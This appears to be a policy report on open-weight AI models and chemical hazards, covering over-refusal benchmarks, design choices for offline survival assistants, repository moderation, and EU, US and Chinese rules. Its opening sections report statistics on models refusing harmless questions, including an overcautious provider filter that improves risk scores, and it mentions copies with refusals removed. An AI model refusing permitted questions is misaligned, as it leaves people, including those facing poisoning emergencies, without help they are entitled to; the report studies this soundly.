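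The scoring can also make a hosted model look better than it is. If a provider's filter blocks a harmful request, the model gets a perfect risk score of 0 for it. If the filter blocks a harmless request, that doesn't count as a refusal, so an overcautious filter would improve the risk score without worsening the refusal score. Someone who runs the weights at home won't have the provider's filter, so their copy may be riskier than they'd expect from the leaderboard.

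Two 2026 studies found more over-refusal than FORTRESS found in older open models. Lee and colleagues found that open models refused 4.6% of harmless questions in English and 7.9% of those in Korean about Korean settings. Closed models refused 7.0% and 14.7%. A product that works well for English speakers may therefore refuse more harmless questions from people who use another language.

*SSP-Bench* (2026) reports that models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98% to 99% for safety but answered only 78% to 84% of borderline but harmless questions. Models in the study that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. On average, models refused 16.3% of harmless questions about hate and discrimination but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities, so the overall figures may overstate the problem for chemistry.

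An easier test can hide these differences. XSTest contains 450 prompts, some that sound alarming but are harmless and others that are unsafe. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), DeepSeek R1 scored 0.95 out of 1 on XSTest and Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.97, but they scored 0.47 and 0.66 on HarmBench's direct requests for harm. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page lists the test as saturated, which means top scores no longer distinguish models well.

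Wang and colleagues offer a better way to compare models in chemistry. They multiply the share of harmless requests that a model answers by the share of dangerous ones that it refuses, then take the square root. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 refused nearly every dangerous request but also about 95% of the harmless ones, so it scored only 23%. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered nearly everything and scored almost zero. GPT-5.5 had the best score for established controlled compounds, about 85%, but its score fell to 67% for less familiar designer drugs. It may have learned which compounds are notorious without learning what makes a compound dangerous.

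Safety training can create the same problem in a chemistry model. After the safety training in *SafeMol* (2026), a model refused some requests for laboratory procedures involving harmless molecules. These refusals depended little on how closely the molecules resembled dangerous ones, so a user would struggle to predict when the model would refuse.

None of these tests separately measures how often models refuse urgent questions about fumes, poisoning or storage. The nearest evidence is reassuring but concerns closed models and general medicine. In *HealMed* (2026), four closed models explicitly refused between 0% and 0.44% of medical questions across nine languages. They refused none in English, although GPT-4o refused 2% in Zulu. Most medical questions don't name a poison, so the refusal rate for poisoning questions could be higher. If an open model refused them as often as Llama 3.1 405B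 refused harmless CBRNE questions, it would refuse 44 of every 1,000.

Developers can reduce over-refusal without giving up safety. *BioTIER* (2026) cites research that achieved this by training models to reason through pairs of similar requests. *SafeSearch* (2025) rewarded a search assistant for being helpful as well as safe, and the assistant refused fewer than 15% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Some of the answers counted as refusals declined the risky part of a request and offered a safe alternative. A model that won't explain how to make a gas but tells the user to get into fresh air and call for help has done most of what an emergency requires, even if a test counts its answer as a refusal.

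### What the maker of an assistant can choose

The simplest option is to leave the model out. Project NOMAD lets owners install only the library, so there is no model to refuse a question or invent a procedure. The owner then has to find the right page, which is hard in a panic.

A maker who includes a model in a survival kit still decides what the kit's library contains. First-aid manuals and poison leaflets belong there, while a handbook of industrial chemistry probably doesn't. This choice affects both misuse and accuracy. Even a filtered model can use a hazardous text from the library. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026), models given deliberately altered medical evidence often followed it, and an automated check of 1,600 answers and a manual check of 100 found no refusals. One bad document could therefore do more damage than a gap in the library, especially if the owner can add files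 that nobody has reviewed.

The maker can go further and have the assistant answer only from vetted documents, showing the passage it used. In multiple-choice tests by Kang and colleagues, small models were more accurate at first aid when they had access to official manuals. The tests didn't include people seeking hazardous help, so they don't show whether this design prevents misuse. Telling the model to use only the documents may not be enough. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, models usually kept answering when the researchers supplied no evidence. A stricter design would have the program running the model check for a relevant passage and show a fixed message if there isn't one. That would also turn away people whose problem the documents don't cover, which is another form of over-refusal.

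When a message suggests poisoning, the program could show a fixed page with the numbers for poison control and the emergency services before the model writes anything. A voice call sometimes works where a data connection doesn't. The numbers differ between countries, so the owner would need to set them when installing the product. Words such as "swallowed" or "fumes" could trigger the page, and a false alarm would delay the user by only a few seconds.

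Salvi and colleagues tested a related idea, replacing unsafe first-aid answers with a fixed message, and it helped only slightly. Their version relied on the small model to detect its own mistakes, which a page triggered by the user's words wouldn't require. They graded written answers and didn't study whether people would call a number on the screen, so the benefit of pointing users to poison control is still a reasonable guess.

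### Repositories and hosts

Most of these choices belong to whoever makes the product. Repositories, the sites that distribute weights, have some control over which models are easy to find. The best known, Hugging Face, can remove content and suspend accounts, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a summary by the terms-tracking site ConductAtlas. Uploaders must also take steps to reduce the risk that others could use their content to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Instructions for a chemical attack might count as pro-terror material, but ordinary hazardous chemistry probably wouldn't.

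Hugging Face built its rules largely around consent, so they are poorly suited to chemistry. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* explains that the rules concern what users see and how the site's content represents people. That makes sense for a fake sexual image, where the victim is the person pictured. But a model that gives poisoning advice shows its user only what the user asked for, and the possible victim never appears on the site.

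Hugging Face relies partly on complaints to enforce its rules. Its *Moderation* page says that anyone can report a repository, which opens a public discussion. The results can be uneven. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that the site removed models that imitated the Chinese president but kept similar ones of Joe Biden. The *Hugging Face* guide from Australia's online-safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, notes that people have reported harmful models on the site despite the company's rules. It also says that a partner company scans models for malicious code, which protects the user's computer but doesn't check a model's output for harmful content.

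A repository could decline to list model copies whose refusals someone has removed, like the two in the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. Casual users would then be less likely to come across them. Removing a listing doesn't delete copies that people already have, and none of the sources on these policies measures whether removals reduce misuse.

Terms of use are weaker still unless someone enforces them. Biohub's *Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers tools for scientific research, forbids work on chemical or biological weapons. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that all ten leading developers examined in 2023 published the uses they prohibited, but only three disclosed how they enforced the rules.

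Companies that host open models on their own servers can do more, because every request passes through their systems. The 22-model audit used hosted models, and most of them still helped with most of the risk-group compounds, which suggests that many hosts don't do much about chemistry. A host could run a screen like ChemGuard-MS for all its customers, who couldn't switch it off, and its staff could review the requests that the screen held.

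## Who decides whether a model may be released, and under what rules?

For the most part, the developer decides. Neither the European Union nor the United States requires a company to get a licence before publishing a model's weights, and China mainly regulates chatbot services. The EU's rules cover chemical weapons, but the strictest rules apply only to very large models. The main American order of 2026 on testing AI models covers only hacking. Laws on chemical weapons and their ingredients apply regardless of what information someone gets from a model, but they can't make every dangerous product unavailable.

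### Who can act, and when

A developer has the most control over a model but loses nearly all of it when it publishes the weights. Before then, the developer can filter the training text, test an altered copy, delay the release or keep the weights private. Afterwards, a repository can remove its listing, a host can screen requests, and the maker of a survival assistant can choose a different model. None of these companies can control a copy on someone's laptop. A government can impose duties on all of them, regulate chemical sellers and prosecute people who misuse chemicals.

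Developers have no common standard for deciding whether to release a model. One company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, as Özcan and colleagues point out. They add that in 2025 Meta published its most advanced open models without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, gives the release of gpt-oss as an example. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting tests comparable to OpenAI's. The two companies may have run good tests in private, but nobody outside them could tell.

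### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, including foreign developers that offer their models in the EU. They must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two.

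The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate models trained with fewer operations as posing it. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens, so the version with 405 billion parameters took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the threshold. The version with 8 billion parameters took about 7 × 10²³, or 7% of the threshold, yet it answered more than half of the WMDP chemistry questions correctly. Most models small enough for a survival assistant will therefore not be subject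 to the strictest duties, which spares small developers a burden. Larger models usually contain more knowledge, but the amount of training is only a rough guide to a model's chemical knowledge.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Signatories with systemic-risk models must assess four risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk. The definition of CBRN risk covers accidents as well as attacks, and includes help with acquiring or releasing a dangerous material. Shanghai AI Lab's chemistry tests largely leave out acquisition and release.

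Signatories to the code agree to use safeguards that can withstand deliberate attacks, including fine-tuning, and to take account of how they will distribute the model. A developer would find it hard to meet that standard with refusal training in a downloadable model. According to Özcan and colleagues, because open models are hard to monitor after release, the code encourages their developers to focus on safeguards before release and to warn downstream companies about the risks.

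Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Collecting a fine from a company with few assets in Europe could be difficult. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model, which would remove the official download but not existing copies.

The rules also rarely apply to people who alter models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the change used more than a third of the computation that went into the original, and removing a model's refusals takes far less than that.

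### The American rules

The federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) encourages open models but treats the choice between open and closed release as the developer's.

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. It directs federal agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order mentions neither chemistry nor biology, so a model that knew a great deal about chemical weapons but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The order also states that its section on models does not authorise a mandatory licence for publishing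 one.

Outsiders can't examine the details of the rules. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI companies objected to the secrecy, which critics said could give some developers a head start. Representative Lori Trahan co-sponsors an alternative, the FRONTIER Act, which would put a civilian agency in charge. She argued that oversight belongs "where it can be seen and questioned".

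CAISI (since renamed CAISSI), the federal testing centre that assessed GLM-5.2, covers chemical weapons. Its evaluations focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre relies on voluntary agreements and signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

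NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none, which are the right versions to test before an open release. The announcement doesn't give the number of evaluations that covered chemistry. CAISI has no power to stop a release, and it assessed GLM-5.2 after the weights were public.

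On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". The commitments are voluntary and concern internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

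An auditor could check whether a company follows its own rules on chemical risk. But the signatories include no Chinese developer.

The clearest American rule on chemistry is a California law that took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks. These include the risk that a model gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical weapon and so contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. The law doesn't let the state block a release.

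California's law also handles marginal risk better than some company policies. It excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form, but only if the source isn't an AI model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook but not a competitor's open model, so the baseline doesn't rise each time someone publishes a more capable model.

### China's rules

The best open models come from China, so Chinese rules could matter more than any others. Özcan and colleagues found that, as of July 2025, China's 2023 measures on generative AI applied to both open and closed models but focused on content control, intellectual property and users' rights. The measures govern services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't apply to someone abroad who downloads the weights and runs them at home.

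A Chinese standards committee's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from September 2025, includes the spread of knowledge about chemical weapons among the risks of AI, but it is guidance and carries no penalties. The government also promotes openness. TheZvi's *The Week in AI Governance* describes China's AI action plan as mostly general statements, including calls for open models.

| Rule | Binding on developers? | Reaches chemistry? | Can it stop publication? |
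|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, for systemic-risk models | The Commission can order a withdrawal |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Yes | Signatories agree not to release a model with unacceptable risk |
| California law | Yes, for the largest models | Yes | No |
| US order of June 2026 | Voluntary | No, only hacking | No |
| CAISSI testing agreements | Voluntary | Within the centre's remit | No |
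| White House accord | Voluntary | Through companies' own controls | No |
| China's 2023 measures | Yes, for public services in China | Not a focus | Not aimed at downloads |

### Do chemical weapons laws limit the harm anyway?

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans developing, making, acquiring, stockpiling and using chemical weapons. It counts any toxic chemical or precursor as a weapon unless it is meant for a permitted use, such as industry, medicine or protection, and its type and quantity fit that use. Chlorine is therefore legal for treating water but becomes a chemical weapon if someone releases it at a crowd. All 193 member states must make the banned acts crimes, even when the weapon is a compound that a model suggested and that is not listed in the convention.

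The treaty also forbids helping anyone to commit the acts it prohibits. That ban would be hard to apply to a company that publishes a general-purpose model for ordinary uses, and the treaty has no rule about what knowledge a model may contain.

Criminal law mostly applies after the harm is done, and it deters only people who fear being caught. Controls on precursors can take effect earlier. EU law, for example, bars members of the public from buying certain explosives precursors above set concentrations without a licence, and it requires sellers to report suspicious purchases. A shop assistant may therefore notice a suspicious purchase that the developer of an offline model could not see, whether the buyer learned from a model or a book.

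The historical record is fairly encouraging. *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026), published by West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, concludes that terrorists since the attacks of 11 September 2001 have only experimented with crude versions of these weapons, which killed few people. That fits Jogalekar's view that scarce materials are the main obstacle to amateurs making nerve agents. But the record doesn't show how much of this is due to controls rather than to attackers' lack of skill or their preference for guns and bombs.

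Controls on materials also have gaps. Farms, factories and households need many products that could hurt someone, so no government can restrict them all. Enforcement can be slow. The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026) describes an illegal biological laboratory in a Las Vegas home, which police and the FBI raided in January 2026. The authorities had known since 2023 of a possible link between the city and a similar laboratory in California, but they found the Las Vegas laboratory only after a separate tip. Similar delays could weaken controls on chemicals.

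The OPCW, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, has no authority over the release of AI models. Its Scientific Advisory Board routinely examines how new technologies affect the treaty. The OPCW has warned that AI could make chemistry easier to misuse, but it also sees AI as potentially useful for its own work. In October 2024, it held a conference in Morocco on how AI could help implement the treaty.

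*Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, announced a project to map how malicious groups might get hold of AI and then evaluate whether existing arms-control arrangements could help. UNIDIR's *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (November 2026) finds that the risk of open-source AI spreading among malicious non-state groups is growing and that policy has not kept pace.

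Arms control usually deals with things that inspectors can count, seal or destroy. Anyone can copy a file of model weights in minutes, and an inspector who found one copy would learn little about the others. The Convention's ban on harmful purposes is much easier to apply to attacks planned with AI than its inspections are.

### What the Belfer Center expects

In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues (2026) make nine falsifiable predictions about the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack using hacking, biology or chemistry. An attack counts as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. Casper, who also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, explained the approach to Pazzanese (2026) in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*.

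Casper expects such an attack to involve an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. He also thinks it fairly predictable that the danger lies in biology, chemistry or hacking, areas that developers and government testers already focus on.

The prediction about models is plausible, but it rules out only closed models with good safeguards. If an attacker used a closed model, many people would conclude that its safeguards must have been poor, so the prediction could be hard to disprove. The prediction about subjects doesn't single out chemistry. The definition's threshold also excludes much smaller crimes, such as a poisoning that kills one family, although an offline model might more plausibly contribute to a crime like that than to a mass attack.

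An opinion article in Breaking Defense warns that a major attack might lead to hasty restrictions on distributing models, mandatory surveillance and export controls, which could hold back American companies and benefit China. Özcan and colleagues fear that a single serious misuse could end the open release of models altogether. People who want to keep open models therefore have their own reason to support moderate rules before such an incident happens.

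### Proposals for new rules

Özcan and colleagues favour releasing models in tiers. Evaluators would judge the risk of publishing a model with a given level of capability, then decide whether the model was safe to release under current conditions or needed more safeguards. More advanced models would face stricter conditions. For some, only verified users with an approved purpose might get the weights, as with some medical databases. This would leave most models open and concentrate the restrictions on the few that might be dangerous.

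It is hard to decide where one tier should end and the next begin. Nobody has published agreed boundaries, and for chemistry there is little evidence to base them on, since no trial has measured how much models help people. Restricted access can also fail when users receive the weights, because one dishonest or careless user could make them public. A developer could reduce that risk by keeping the model on its own servers and letting verified users work with it there, though the model would then effectively be closed.

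Standard safety tests before release would help set the boundaries for release. If every developer had to run the same chemistry tests on an altered copy of its model, outsiders could compare the results, and a company that tested carefully would be at less of a disadvantage. The Counterfactual proposes that most American restrictions on open models should apply only if the government first finds an unacceptable risk, for example through standard tests of dual-use capability. It seems right to assess the risk before imposing restrictions.

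Developers can train their models to do well on a test whose questions are public, but outsiders can't easily check a secret test. Small developers might struggle to pay for testing, so a cheap first test could determine which models need more expensive tests.

The US government has already used export controls to restrict access to closed models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to make Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 available to any foreign person, including those in the United States. According to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide.

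No company could do that with published weights. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if they are applied at the right points. The obvious points come before publication, such as the sale of the chips that developers need for training. But chip controls are poorly targeted at hazardous chemistry, because they slow down all of a developer's work, including work on medicine, and do nothing about small models that need few chips.

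American export law also generally exempts published information. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule on exporting model weights that covered only closed models, and the Trump administration dropped it that May. Under rules like these, a company could need a licence to let a single foreign customer use a model, but not to publish the model's weights.

The alternative is to control materials instead of information. This would work equally well whether the information came from a Chinese model, an American model or an old textbook, and no one would have to decide which chemistry a model may include. Özcan and colleagues suggest something similar for biology, where companies that make DNA to order could screen requests more strictly. The controls would burden farmers, schools and small businesses that buy chemicals for ordinary reasons. They would help most with substances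 that few people need, and least with common household products.

### The case against restricting open models

Restrictions would take capable models away from independent researchers, who would then find fewer problems in them. Restrictions would also make hospitals and small companies more dependent on a few large suppliers.

The economic gains from openness are uncertain. Özcan and colleagues cite estimates that open science adds €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the EU's economy and that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but those figures aren't specific to AI. Restricting a few very capable models would put only a small part of any such gain at risk. Some advocates also have commercial interests. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* mentions that Nvidia, which sells the chips that run open-weight models, led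 a letter supporting them.

People in poorer countries could lose the most, since they may be unable to afford a closed service or connect to it reliably. ComplexDiscovery's *2026 AI Safety Report Flags Escalating Threats* notes that open weights particularly help organisations with few resources. The code-sharing site GitHub counted nearly 150,000 open generative-AI projects in 2024, 98% more than the year before, and saw a surge of contributors from Africa, Asia and Latin America. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, 64 signatories endorsed open-source AI for the public, but Britain and the United States did not sign.

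A ban on publishing weights would also raise questions of free expression. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a US appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are different, since no one can read billions of numbers as an argument or explanation. A court might still protect them, because researchers publish and study them to share what they have learned. A rule requiring testing before release would probably be easier to defend than a ban, but it could still face a legal challenge.

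The most practical objection is that other countries' models would remain available. If the United States stopped American companies from publishing capable models, an attacker could download a Chinese model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro instead. American researchers would have fewer domestic models to work with, and users elsewhere would depend more on Chinese ones. Like the marginal-risk argument, this objection is much weaker for a model well ahead of the rest.

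It is also a weak argument against filtering or careful testing, because a company can do both and still publish its model. Z.ai and Moonshot have begun to take such steps, though neither has described doing so for chemistry.
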